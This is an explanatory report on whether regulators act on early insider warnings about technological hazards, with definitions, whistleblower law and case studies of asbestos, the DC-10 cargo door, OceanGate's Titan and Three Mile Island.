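# Do regulators heed early insider warnings about technological risks before harm occurs?

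## What counts as an early insider warning, and as heeding it

An insider warning is a statement that a technology or firm may cause serious harm, made by someone with working knowledge of it. Engineers, physicians and scientists have given such warnings about machines, drugs, power plants and, more recently, AI models, sometimes years before anyone was harmed. The person giving the warning can seldom remove the danger alone. That usually requires an agency with the legal power to order a recall or refuse a licence, or a legislature that can create such an agency.

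Societies let firms build new technologies partly because they believe insiders will notice serious problems and regulators will listen. That belief may be mistaken. Most warnings may also be wrong, in which case much official inaction is sound judgment. People who argue about regulators' record often define a response differently, with some counting a parliamentary hearing and others nothing short of a ban. This section therefore defines what counts as an early insider warning and as heeding it.

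### The terms

Researchers mostly study whistleblowing, which is narrower than insider warnings. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, defined it as the disclosure, by present or former members of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control, to a person or body that may be able to act. *The Sound of Silence*, a literature review from Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, describes this as perhaps the most widely used definition. In this report, an *insider* is anyone with working knowledge of the technology or the firm, including employees, contractors, and academics who have studied the technology for years but never worked for its maker. For example, *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010), a report by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on reprisals against federal staff, describes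 a body armour designer who complained that the Army's specifications could leave soldiers maimed or dead.

A warning is *early* if it comes before the harm, while action could still prevent it. A Department of Homeland Security employee gave an early warning when he reported that a machine for detecting explosives in luggage failed 10 percent of the time, because he feared a bomb on some future flight. How early the warning comes also matters. *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer 2016), a study of how governments misjudge dangers from beyond their borders, describes a trade-off in forecasting military attacks. A correct forecast six months ahead is very hard to make but leaves most options open, while one a couple of hours ahead is much easier but comes when most options have gone.

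*Credible at the time* means that evidence and expertise supported the warning, and that a competent official could have checked them when it arrived. Judging credibility as of that date guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. American law has a similar test, in the U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees*. A disinterested observer, with the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out, must be able to reasonably reach the employee's conclusion. The employee does not have to be right, and a bad motive does not disqualify the disclosure. Listeners commonly dismiss warnings because of the motive behind them. Near and Miceli begin with an example, a disgruntled worker at a nuclear plant whose complaint about unrepaired flaws listeners could attribute to resentment.

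The standard for a regulator has to differ from the statute in one respect. The statute assumes an observer who has the employee's facts, but an official has only what the employee can show. A warning that rests on test results held inside the firm may be reasonable and still be impossible for the official to check. By contrast, the chief of the US Park Police disclosed that two officers, instead of the recommended four, were patrolling the Baltimore-Washington Parkway and that accidents had increased. Anyone with access to the rosters and crash reports could have confirmed this.

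A *regulator* is a public body with legal power over the technology, as the US Food and Drug Administration has over medicines. Where no such body exists, the question applies to the legislature or executive that could create one. *Heeding* a warning means taking action aimed at the danger because of the warning. An agency heeds the employee's report if it pulls the faulty luggage scanner from service because of it. Thanking the employee and opening a file does not count, nor does replacing the scanner a year later to save money.

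Legal language can blur this line. The European Union's whistleblower protection law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), normally requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. But the directive counts anything from prosecution to closing the procedure as "follow-up", so an authority could meet every deadline without reducing the danger.

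### Danger and law-breaking

In many legal systems, the typical whistleblower reports that somebody broke a rule. An insider who warns early about a new technology may have no violation to report, because no rule yet covers it. The firm may be doing something dangerous even if it is acting lawfully, openly and with its board's approval.

Protection laws handle this gap differently. The EU directive covers only "breaches", which are acts or omissions that are unlawful or that defeat the purpose of certain EU rules, in fields such as product safety, transport and nuclear safety. It includes reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur, but even a future breach must concern an existing rule. Member states may go further in national law. California's general whistleblower statute also covers only violations of law, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report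 of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy paper. By contrast, *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (1998), the whistleblowing chapter of British employment legislation, lists danger to any individual's health or safety as a separate ground from crime and breach of a legal obligation, and the danger need only be likely.

In the United States, legal protection for insiders who warn of a danger varies by employer, industry and state. The U.S. Code forbids reprisals against federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and it lists that danger separately from any violation of law. An engineer at a private company has to rely on a statute specific to the industry or state. Bullock and Arnold cite a federal provision for railroad workers who report a hazardous safety condition, and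 an Illinois law whose wording resembles that of the federal employee provision. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects similar disclosures by certain staff at frontier AI developers.

To decide whether a danger is substantial and specific, judges look at how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted the report on the luggage scanner because a bomb on an airliner would be catastrophic and the government's elaborate screening was a sign that the threat was real. It rejected a report that security guards, short of ammunition, carried six shotgun shells instead of 25, because it considered a future attack on the guards speculative. In the parkway case, a federal appeals court ruled for the police chief, partly because accidents had already happened.

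For anyone interested in early warnings this is awkward. The test favours dangers that are near, or that have already hurt someone, and the earlier an insider speaks the weaker the claim to protection becomes. Great severity can make up for some of that, as the scanner ruling shows, but only some. Meanwhile a report of a fairly trivial breach can earn protection even if nobody was ever at risk. An Air Force employee who complained of toxic dust from sandblasting could rely on a specific workplace safety regulation, whether or not the dust met the test for danger. With no regulation, he would have had to prove the danger. (He was coughing up blood, so he managed that as well.)

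A statement can be an insider warning whether or not the law protects it. The body-armour designer's complaint, for example, would have been one even without legal protection. But the law does affect how many such warnings people outside the organisation hear.

### The stages a warning must pass

Between the insider's first worry and the removal of the danger, a warning has to get through six stages:

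1. It leaves the firm.
2. It reaches a body with power over the danger.
3. Officials there understand it.
4. They investigate it.
5. They take action aimed at the danger.
6. The action is sufficient, in size and in time.

A case can fail at any of these, and the label "ignored warning" is often used for all of them. The regulator is responsible only for failures that come after the warning has arrived. If a manager withholds the memo, or the engineer decides that speaking up is not worth the risk to their career, officials have no warning to heed. PeaceLab's *Warning about conflicts and pandemics* (2020), an article on a German peace and security forum, recalls that critics of the response to the coronavirus accused American and British leaders of ignoring warnings and Chinese officials of suppressing them, which is a different charge.

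Insiders and public authorities share responsibility for getting a warning to the right office. If an insider reports to an authority that lacks competence over the matter, the EU directive obliges that authority to pass the report to one that has it, so a warning lost between two agencies is a public failure. Bullock and Arnold expect that, by default, a government will also have no clear chain of command for processing the reports it receives, and they recommend a dedicated office or hotline with procedures for acting on them.

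Blame for a failure of understanding is harder to place. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue for separating signs and indications from actual warnings, which scholars of conflict prevention often lump together. A worrying table of test results is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone states what may happen. Meyer's example is the genocide in Rwanda. Writers have quoted many apparently high-quality early warnings of it, but some of these, on closer inspection, lack specificity or credibility, or are not warnings at all. An official who failed to act on a vague cable is in a different position from one who had a clear statement and lacked the expertise to follow it. Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two former National Security Council officials, include both kinds of problem in a list of reasons for failure drawn from past disasters. According to Garber (2017), in *Warnings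 Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review of their book, the list includes decision-makers who cannot grasp the underlying data and warners with an off-putting manner.

The last stage is easy to forget because by then there is already a visible response. Clarke and Eddy caution against responses that consist of further study or are too small for the threat. Meyer notes that flood protection and vaccination programmes need a minimum scale to work at all, so half a flood wall may give no protection.

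Insiders are less likely to give a warning if they expect nothing to come of it. Near and Miceli cite a survey answered by roughly 7,800 federal employees, in which about 80 percent named the prospect of having an effect as one of the two most important considerations in deciding whether to report. About 40 percent named protection from reprisal. A regulator with a reputation for doing nothing may therefore be partly to blame even for warnings that never reached it.

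### Four outcomes, and which of them anyone hears about

Some warnings are correct and some are false, and officials heed some of each. That gives four outcomes.

| | Heeded | Not heeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct warning** | The harm shrinks or never comes. Seldom known, because nothing happened. | A missed warning. People suffer harm and an inquiry finds the memo. Usually well known. |
| **False alarm** | Money, time or a useful product lost for little or no benefit. Known when the cost is large and visible. | Nothing happens, and rightly. Almost never known. |

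Action taken only after the harm does not count as heeding a warning, so the warning is classed as missed. Action that comes in time but is too weak does count, with a note that it was insufficient. A warning is a false alarm if the danger was real but far smaller than stated. The 2009 swine flu outbreak illustrates this kind of error, although no insider at a firm set off the alarm. According to Meyer, the World Health Organization accurately judged the probable spread of the virus but was slow to recognise and communicate that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted.

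Cases in the table's left-hand column are hard to classify. When officials act and no disaster follows, outsiders can't tell whether the warning was correct without separate evidence, such as a later laboratory test or injuries in a country that allowed the same product. Missed warnings are easier to identify because there is a disaster, a commission and a dated memo. A collection of famous cases is therefore selected on the outcome and comes largely from the top right-hand cell.

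How many cases fall in the other cells is unknown. Meyer observes that until recently researchers studied over-reaction less than under-reaction, and that nobody knows which is more frequent. He also thinks it is risky to study only the misses, because the obvious remedy, more warnings and a greater readiness to act on them, could lead to costly over-reaction and eventually to paralysis. People may not be good at distinguishing the two errors, although for a regulator they are very different and harm different people. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested how much people would pay for a warning signal, and found behaviour most consistent with a rule of thumb that treats a false alarm and a missed danger as the same kind of mistake.

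There are three main views on how cases are distributed across the four cells. The first is that regulators wait for harm, and that even good warnings have little effect until there are victims. The second is that officials are right to discount most warnings, since most are wrong or too vague to act on. The third is that regulators do act early, under identifiable conditions. Meyer, De Franco and Otto take this approach to violent conflict, asking when warnings persuade foreign-policy makers. Which view is right depends on how often officials heed correct warnings, how far a competent official could have known of the danger at the time, whether heeding the warning would have prevented the harm, and whether AI is enough like the older technologies for their record to apply.

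## The view that regulators wait until people are hurt

The best-known cases support the first view, that regulators wait for harm. The fullest statement of this view comes from the European Environment Agency, an official body that supplies the European Union with environmental information. The agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories, in 2001 and a second volume in 2013. In both, the editors argue that governments could have acted much sooner on what people already knew.

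### How the agency built its case

For the first volume, the agency chose fourteen well-known hazards, including asbestos, benzene and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and asked specialists to write the history of each. Every specialist had to answer the same four questions: when the first credible scientific "early warning" of potential harm appeared; what main actions regulators and others took or failed to take, and when; what costs and benefits followed, and who bore them; and what later decision-makers could learn. The editors wanted conclusions based on "the spirit of the times", not hindsight.

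In its second question, the agency asked for the main actions, effective or not, rather than the date of the first effective one, and left the authors to judge which had worked. Two careful people can therefore look at the same history and measure delays that differ by decades.

Many of the authors had taken part in the events they were judging. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, discovered the hole in it. Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The agency pointed this out itself and explained that it had approached only people who had already studied the case at length. That is a fair reason, but someone who has spent a career on a hazard may be inclined to date the first credible warning early and to find it more convincing than an official of the day would have.

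The second volume had seven questions, outside peer review and, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, a notice of its publication, twenty new case studies. Nine of its chapters cover older health hazards that governments had been slow to control, such as leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and the pesticide DDT. In these the editors found "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action". They also found that the companies responsible had been slow and sometimes obstructive. (A further chapter deals with false alarms, which the editors consider rare.)

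The agency drew twelve lessons from the first volume. Many concern the general quality of official thinking. For example, officials should scrutinise a product's claimed benefits along with its risks, and allow for the conditions in which people will really use it. A few directly concern insiders. Governments should provide for long-term monitoring and research into early warnings, and use lay and local knowledge as well as specialist expertise. Under the twelfth lesson, which would change the most, officials should avoid "paralysis by analysis" and reduce a potential harm once they have "reasonable grounds for concern".

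In effect this lowers the burden of proof. An official would have to show only that the worry is reasonable and the precaution worth its drawbacks, not that a product is dangerous. The agency's model is John Snow, a London physician who investigated a cholera outbreak in 1854 and found that nearly all of the first 83 people to die around Golden Square had drawn water from the same pump. He recommended disabling it, and the authorities removed the handle the next day. Most of the relevant scientists rejected his theory, and Robert Koch did not identify the microbe for another thirty years. But if Snow had been wrong, the only harm would have been that some residents were annoyed at having to walk farther for water.

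Few precautions against an industrial product are that cheap. The agency accepts this, and its account of precaution includes the principle that the cost of preventing a hazard should not be out of proportion to the likely benefit. It complains that governments rarely compared the two.

### A hundred years of asbestos

*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, traces the warnings back to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged, glass-like particles. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians and policymakers. Nobody refuted these observations or did much about them.

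Deane's warning does not quite meet this report's definition of early, because doctors had already attributed some lung injuries to the work. It was early only for the far larger number of people who fell ill later. This makes the case an imperfect test of whether officials act before harm. It also makes the record look worse, because the British government waited for decades after people were hurt.

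In 1906 a London hospital doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry into industrial diseases about a patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man had said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked his claim. Murray also told the inquiry that employers were now taking considerable trouble to keep the dust down, and the inquiry left asbestos out of its list of causes of industrial disease. That same year a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The British Factory Department pressed for better ventilation after experiments on rats in 1911, but in two later inquiries it found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

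Two official inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that two-thirds of those with twenty or more years in the job had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. This finding finally led the British government to act, and in 1931 it introduced the first asbestos dust controls in the world. The controls covered only part of the manufacturing process and did not cover the people who installed and handled the finished product. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under the controls in 37 years.

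In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with long exposure to asbestos at one factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and the company's directors tried to stop him publishing. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to another cancer, mesothelioma, apparently after exposures as short as a few months. Britain's new regulations of 1969 set a dust limit that took no account of either cancer. The government tightened the rules further after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months and was dying of mesothelioma at 47. It adopted a complete ban in 1998.

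The first regulations came 33 years after Deane's report, the first substantial revision after 71 years and the ban after 100. The agency opens its first volume with the 100-year figure, which is the most striking but probably the least fair, because Deane had evidence for controlling dust, and justifying a ban on asbestos would have taken much more. Gee and Greenberg themselves say that most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma only by 1964. The ban came 34 years after that, and a Dutch study suggests that a ban in the mid-1960s would have spared a great many people. The first 33 years are harder to excuse, because dust control was a modest request and officials already had the warning in their own annual reports.

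### The DC-10 cargo door

Officials can excuse slow action on asbestos because the diseases it causes take decades to appear, but they have no such excuse with an aircraft door. The DC-10, a wide-bodied airliner made by McDonnell Douglas, went into service in August 1971. Its rear cargo door had several safeguards. An electric motor drove the latches shut, and a ground worker then pulled down a handle that slid locking pins behind them and closed a small vent. If the latches were not fully closed, the pins could not slide into place and the vent would stay open, so the aircraft could not pressurise normally.

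In practice, a strong push defeated all of these safeguards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes in its *Aircraft Accident Report American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) how about 120 pounds of force on the handle bent the mechanism enough to close the vent with the pins out of place. The same bending could give the pilots a false signal that the door was safe.

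On 12 June 1972, a ground worker at Detroit forced the cargo door's handle with his knee. The door tore away near Windsor, Ontario, at almost 12,000 feet. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure still in the cabin pushed the floor down onto the control cables beneath it. The pilots lost the use of the rudder and the controls of one engine, but got back to Detroit with all 67 people alive, eleven of them with minor injuries.

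There had been signs of trouble before this near miss. Time's later article *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, knew that a cargo door had blown off during tests in 1970 and had ordered the company to correct the problem.

Within a month of Windsor, two sets of people had written down what might happen next. The first was Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that had built the fuselage and its doors. Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, a trade-press history, reports that Applegate wrote in a memo to his boss, J.B. Hurt, that the door's basic safety was getting progressively worse. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, an aviation company's account of the case, quotes the memo, dated fifteen days after Windsor. Applegate thought more doors would inevitably open over the next twenty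 years, and expected this to "usually result in the loss of the airplane". According to MiGFlug, the memo never went to McDonnell Douglas and only came out later, through lawyers.

The second warning came from the NTSB, which wrote to the FAA on 6 July asking for two changes. One was a lock that made it physically impossible to close the handle and vent unless the pins were fully engaged. The other was a set of relief vents between the cabin and the hold, so that losing a door would put less load on the floor. John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, replied the next day that airlines were already checking the doors every 100 hours and would fit modifications from two of the maker's bulletins within 300 hours. He said the FAA would consider the NTSB's proposals, though complete venting might not be feasible.

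The letter contained no order. The FAA usually handles a problem of this size with an airworthiness directive, which the reference entry *DC-10 Case* describes as a public document with the force of law. MiGFlug reports that the FAA drafted one but did not release it. Instead, Shaffer made what several accounts call a gentleman's agreement with the company, which would send airlines its own service bulletins. Airlines could legally ignore these. American Airlines had not yet carried out a bulletin on the door's wiring when it lost the door over Windsor, though that bulletin was only thirteen days old.

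Shaffer later maintained that a bulletin works as well as a directive. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, written weeks after the next accident, cites congressional records showing that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months after the bulletin. One unmodified aircraft was on McDonnell Douglas's assembly line at the time of the agreement. Three company inspectors signed records for a change to its door that nobody had made, and the company delivered the aircraft to Turkish Airlines.

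On 3 March 1974, the cargo door of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 came off shortly after take-off from Paris. The floor gave way, the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's service bulletin had relied on a small window for checking the latches and a notice with locking instructions. Time reported that the man who closed the door could not read. The NTSB had asked for a lock that did not depend on anyone reading instructions.

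The FAA issued a binding order three days later. In a letter to the FAA that month, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27* (1974), the NTSB called the order the agency's first mandatory action on the door. The order made three of the company's bulletins compulsory, all older than the NTSB's original request. The NTSB added that the order still did not do what it had asked for in 1972. A newer bulletin, from October 1973, would have done so, but airlines had not been required to follow it.

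The official report on the crash of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 concludes that the risks had already become evident at Windsor and that "no efficacious corrective action had followed" (Accidents Investigation Branch, *Conclusions TC-JAV*, 2008, online copy). The French commission of inquiry recommended that binding directives take precedence whenever safety is at stake, according to a summary by France's air accident investigators (BEA, *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*).

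### OceanGate and the lost email

OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, built a submersible called Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. The hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends, and no government or recognised safety body had certified it. On 18 June 2023 it imploded in the North Atlantic and killed the five people inside. In its August 2025 report, the US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation traced a warning made more than five years before the implosion.

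David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, was OceanGate's director of marine operations. In December 2017 he began inspecting the company's submersible, which the engineers were about to hand over to his team. His report of 18 January 2018 listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and he did not want the submersible used in trials until the company had dealt with them. At a two-hour meeting the next day he argued for more tests of the hull, but the chief executive, Stockton Rush, disagreed. OceanGate fired Lochridge on 23 January, in a letter that described the two men as "at an impasse".

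Two weeks later Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Legally, the complaint was about his firing. OSHA handles cases under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers to retaliate against seafarers who report safety problems. But he also described the danger, above all Rush's plan to test the hull at Titanic depths with himself and others on board.

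The Coast Guard is responsible for safety at sea, and on 26 February an OSHA investigator emailed it about the case. The email was addressed to someone who had previously monitored such complaints as a side duty. It could still have reached the right colleague, because the same person forwarded other OSHA emails received before and after it. Coast Guard forensic examiners established after the implosion that this one never arrived. Lochridge told the board that he had not approached the Coast Guard about the hull himself.

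Meanwhile, the OSHA investigator handling the complaint had a significant backlog and never began the investigation, even after both sides had sent in their evidence. On 25 June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him among other things of sharing confidential information with OSHA. The investigator recognised the tactic from another case and later called the lawsuit "a big red flag". Washington State had no law in force against suits meant to silence people, because its supreme court had struck down the previous one in 2015.

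Lochridge withdrew the complaint on 13 December 2018, citing the emotional toll and the lack of progress. The day before, Rush had taken Titan down alone to 3,939 metres. The Coast Guard eventually saw OceanGate's name in August 2019, when OSHA sent it two spreadsheets of cases. The more recent spreadsheet listed the company's case as settled, and nobody pursued it.

The board found that the absence of a timely OSHA investigation, combined with poor communication and coordination between the agencies, "was a missed opportunity for potential early government intervention". It said such intervention "may have resulted in" OceanGate either seeking to comply with regulations or abandoning its Titanic plans, but it did not find that the five people would have lived. The board did not list the missed opportunity among the causes, which are almost entirely OceanGate's failings but include the lack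 of effective rules for submersibles. It also concluded that no negligence or incompetence by Coast Guard staff had contributed to the deaths. That conclusion deserves slightly less weight than the others because the Coast Guard was investigating itself.

The "may" is needed because Lochridge had warned about Titan's first hull, which never went to the Titanic, and the hull that imploded was its replacement. On a deep dive in April 2019, a passenger heard noises like gunshots from the first hull, and in May a pilot found a crack that turned out to be about four feet long. OceanGate replaced the hull and did not report the problem to any outside authority.

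OSHA has since started sending every complaint of this kind to a shared Coast Guard inbox that a full-time duty team monitors. The board also recommended a formal agreement between the two agencies, including steps for intervening immediately while a complaint is pending. Either agency could have proposed these inexpensive changes at any time, but they came only after five people had died.

### Where the warnings stopped

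The DC-10 and OceanGate warnings failed at different stages. Applegate's memo, the most famous document in the DC-10 case, failed at the first stage because it apparently never left Convair, so it is not evidence of how the FAA responds to warnings.

The FAA did, however, receive nearly the same warning from the NTSB, nine days after Applegate wrote. The NTSB's investigators did not work for the manufacturer, but they count as insiders here because they had working knowledge of the door from examining it and testing its mechanism. Their letter reached the right agency, and its head, Shaffer, answered within a day. It is less clear whether the FAA heeded the warning. Shaffer could point to real modifications, but the manufacturer had issued those bulletins before the NTSB wrote, so the NTSB's advice was not why the FAA backed them. By the definition used here, the FAA missed the warning at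 the fifth stage, where officials must act on the danger. Someone who treats the Windsor accident itself as the warning could fairly say that the FAA heeded it but did too little.

Lochridge's warning got out of the company but failed at the second stage. OSHA had his complaint but could rule only on the firing, and the Coast Guard, which had authority over vessels, did not have the complaint. This was still a public failure, but it differs from the one the first view describes because no Coast Guard official read about the hull and decided to wait.

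So only the DC-10 case fits the view closely. The FAA had a specific warning that it could check, supported by a near miss, but issued no binding order on the door until 346 people had died. The European Environment Agency's main remedy, a lower burden of proof, might well have changed the FAA's response in July 1972. It would not have helped where an email never arrived or an investigator had too many cases.

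Both cases were chosen because they ended in harm, so neither can show how regulators usually behave. *Time* reported in 1974 that, by the NTSB's own account, only about half of the design changes it recommended became airworthiness directives. The magazine meant this as a criticism, but it also means that the FAA made about half of the changes mandatory. Some of those directives probably followed fatal crashes and so were not early, but others may have prevented a crash.

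The agency's collections have the same weakness on a larger scale. All fourteen cases in the first volume are hazards that governments had wrongly regarded as harmless. The editors invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but found none of the suggestions suitable. The collections do include some early action by American regulators, such as a 1977 ban on ozone-damaging gases in aerosols, several years before most of Europe.

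One warning at OceanGate did work. In the spring of 2019, the director of engineering refused to approve the first hull for that summer's expedition to the Titanic. Rush had to schedule more test dives, the crack was found, and nobody died in that hull. The engineer lost his job for refusing. His refusal is publicly known largely because five people died in a different hull in 2023.

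## Why officials discount credible warnings

The Federal Aviation Administration had a letter about the DC-10's door in July 1972, and the workplace safety agency had a complaint about OceanGate's hull in 2018. Both agencies did too little in response. Officials discount a warning when they give it less weight than its evidence deserves. Researchers and official inquiries have traced this to the way people judge rare dangers, the way organisations handle information, what voters reward, and what the law allows officials to do. Most famous cases fit several of these explanations, so a single case seldom shows which one was responsible.

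### Events that have never happened, and events that nearly did

Richard Clarke, a former National Security Council official, blames part of the problem on what he calls "first occurrence syndrome", people's difficulty believing in a disaster that has never happened in their memory. *Why we should welcome warnings*, an MIT News report on a talk he gave, uses New Orleans as an example. Experts had said the city was vulnerable, but it had never flooded as badly as it did after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

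Officials are partly right to treat a long run of safe operation as evidence of safety, but when the feared event is rare, that evidence is weaker than it feels. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 400 chance of happening in each year that a reactor runs. The chance of 400 reactor-years without one is (399/400)^400, or about 37 percent, so a spotless record of that length would be unsurprising even if the danger were real.

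The American nuclear industry was in roughly this position in the late 1970s. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated the partial destruction of a reactor in Pennsylvania that March. It noted that American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, long enough to expect such an accident based on figures in a 1974 government study. But after many years in which apparently no member of the public had been hurt, the belief that the plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction".

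Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that near misses often lead people to discount a danger further, even though they show that the event can happen. They distinguish statistical risk, which a person can calculate, from perceived risk, which is how dangerous the situation feels. Managers who escape a failure by luck tend to count the event as a success, so the situation feels safer and they accept more statistical risk than they otherwise would. In one experiment, all participants saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option.

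People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost occurred took more. This suggests that an insider should describe a near miss as a disaster that almost occurred, although the DC-10's investigators treated the Windsor accident that way and still got no order from the regulator.

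These experiments test individuals facing an invented choice, whereas an official has weeks to decide and engineers to consult. They give good reason to think that the bias exists, but they can't show how much of an agency's inaction it explains. Some near misses should reassure people. If a backup valve closes as designed, the incident is evidence that the backup works. Tinsley and her co-authors exclude such cases by counting only good outcomes that depended on chance, but an official reading an incident report may not be able to tell how much chance contributed.

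### Clarke and Eddy's list

Clarke and Eddy collected many such explanations in *Warnings* (2017). They call an expert whose correct warning goes unheeded a "Cassandra", after the figure in Greek myth who could see the future. From their case histories they drew about two dozen factors, in four groups:

- The warning itself, including whether the event has happened before, whether it sounds outlandish and whether any response is available.
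- The decision-makers, who may share responsibility so widely that nobody feels it, lack the expertise to follow the argument, or dislike the remedy on ideological grounds.
- The Cassandra, who is typically a proven technical expert, relies on data, feels personally responsible and may be hard to get along with.
- The critics, who may have a professional stake in the warning being wrong, or may agree with it and say that now is not the time.

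Most of these explanations are plausible, and MIT News reports Clarke's examples of several. A data scientist repeatedly told the credit-reporting firm Equifax that hackers could get in, but several people shared responsibility for acting on the warning. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence who spoke at the same event, pointed to personality, saying that many Cassandras "have a special talent for burning bridges".

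It is much less clear that officials can use the list to decide which warnings to believe. Clarke and Eddy never test this. They would have to score a mix of correct and false warnings without regard to what happened, then check whether the scores distinguished the correct ones. Their main cases are ones they already considered important, and they give only a little space to failed warnings, such as the predictions of mass famine in the 1970s.

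A professional stock picker who writes the blog Bayesian Investor applied the book's factors to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was an enormous fraud. The reviewer scored the warning low, the decision-makers moderate, the Cassandra high and the critics low, and concluded that the book's advice would have given the case a somewhat low priority. Several other warnings came out as a "maybe". The reviewer also complains that the book relies mostly on anecdotes while praising experts who rely on data.

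One blogger's scoring of one fraud isn't a rigorous test either, and the reviewer expects Clarke and Eddy would dispute some of the scores. But officials can't easily use the scores if careful readers disagree about them.

The book compares warnings made in Japan before the 2011 tsunami. Many people had warned that the standard precautions ignored evidence of a huge wave in 869, and at least one of them was persuasive enough to get a nuclear site properly protected. The danger was the same in each case, and the only difference Bayesian Investor could find was that the person who succeeded seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. If that was the reason, the merits of a warning matter less than one would hope. In his talk, Clarke proposed a better sign, which officials can check: whether the person giving the warning has shared the data with other experts and invited them to find the mistake.

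### Three Mile Island

An organisation can also fail to act on a warning without anyone deciding to reject it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle, describes two ways this can happen even when nobody breaks a rule or hides anything. In what she calls structural secrecy, each office sees only its own part of a problem, and doubts drop out of summaries as they move up the hierarchy. In the normalisation of deviance, engineers notice a part behaving in a way that its design does not allow, analyse it, judge the risk acceptable and then use that judgment as the baseline for the next anomaly.

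Vaughan's evidence is very detailed, but it covers only one organisation. Engineers also tolerate some deviations in nearly every complex machine, usually without harm, so an investigator who looks for normalised deviance after a disaster will probably find it.

Three Mile Island is a clearer example of scattered information, because several people had described the accident in advance. Babcock & Wilcox made the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed it. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the top of the cooling system opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed.

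At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressuriser, the tank beneath the valve, rose. The emergency pumps started automatically. The operators had learned to keep the cooling system from filling completely, and they took the rising level to mean there was too much water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was left without water and was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have been safe, even with the valve stuck, if the pumps had stayed on.

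Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated this near miss, but neither told other plants what their operators should do if it happened to them.

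Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, saw how much had depended on luck. Thirteen months before the accident, he wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He strongly urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The department that dealt with customers worried that following his advice might overfill the system. It asked about this but got no clear answer before the accident. Dunn's memo did not leave the firm, so it failed at the first of the six stages a warning must pass.

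More than a year before the accident, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, worked out on paper how the level could rise while the pressure fell. His warning got further, later reaching Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the expert committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety, but none of them alerted the plants before the accident. The NRC also had a warning from one of its own officials, who pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake.

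James Creswell, an NRC inspector whose work covered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, spent more than a year pressing his superiors about how its reactor had behaved. Unsatisfied, he bypassed them and met two of the agency's five commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

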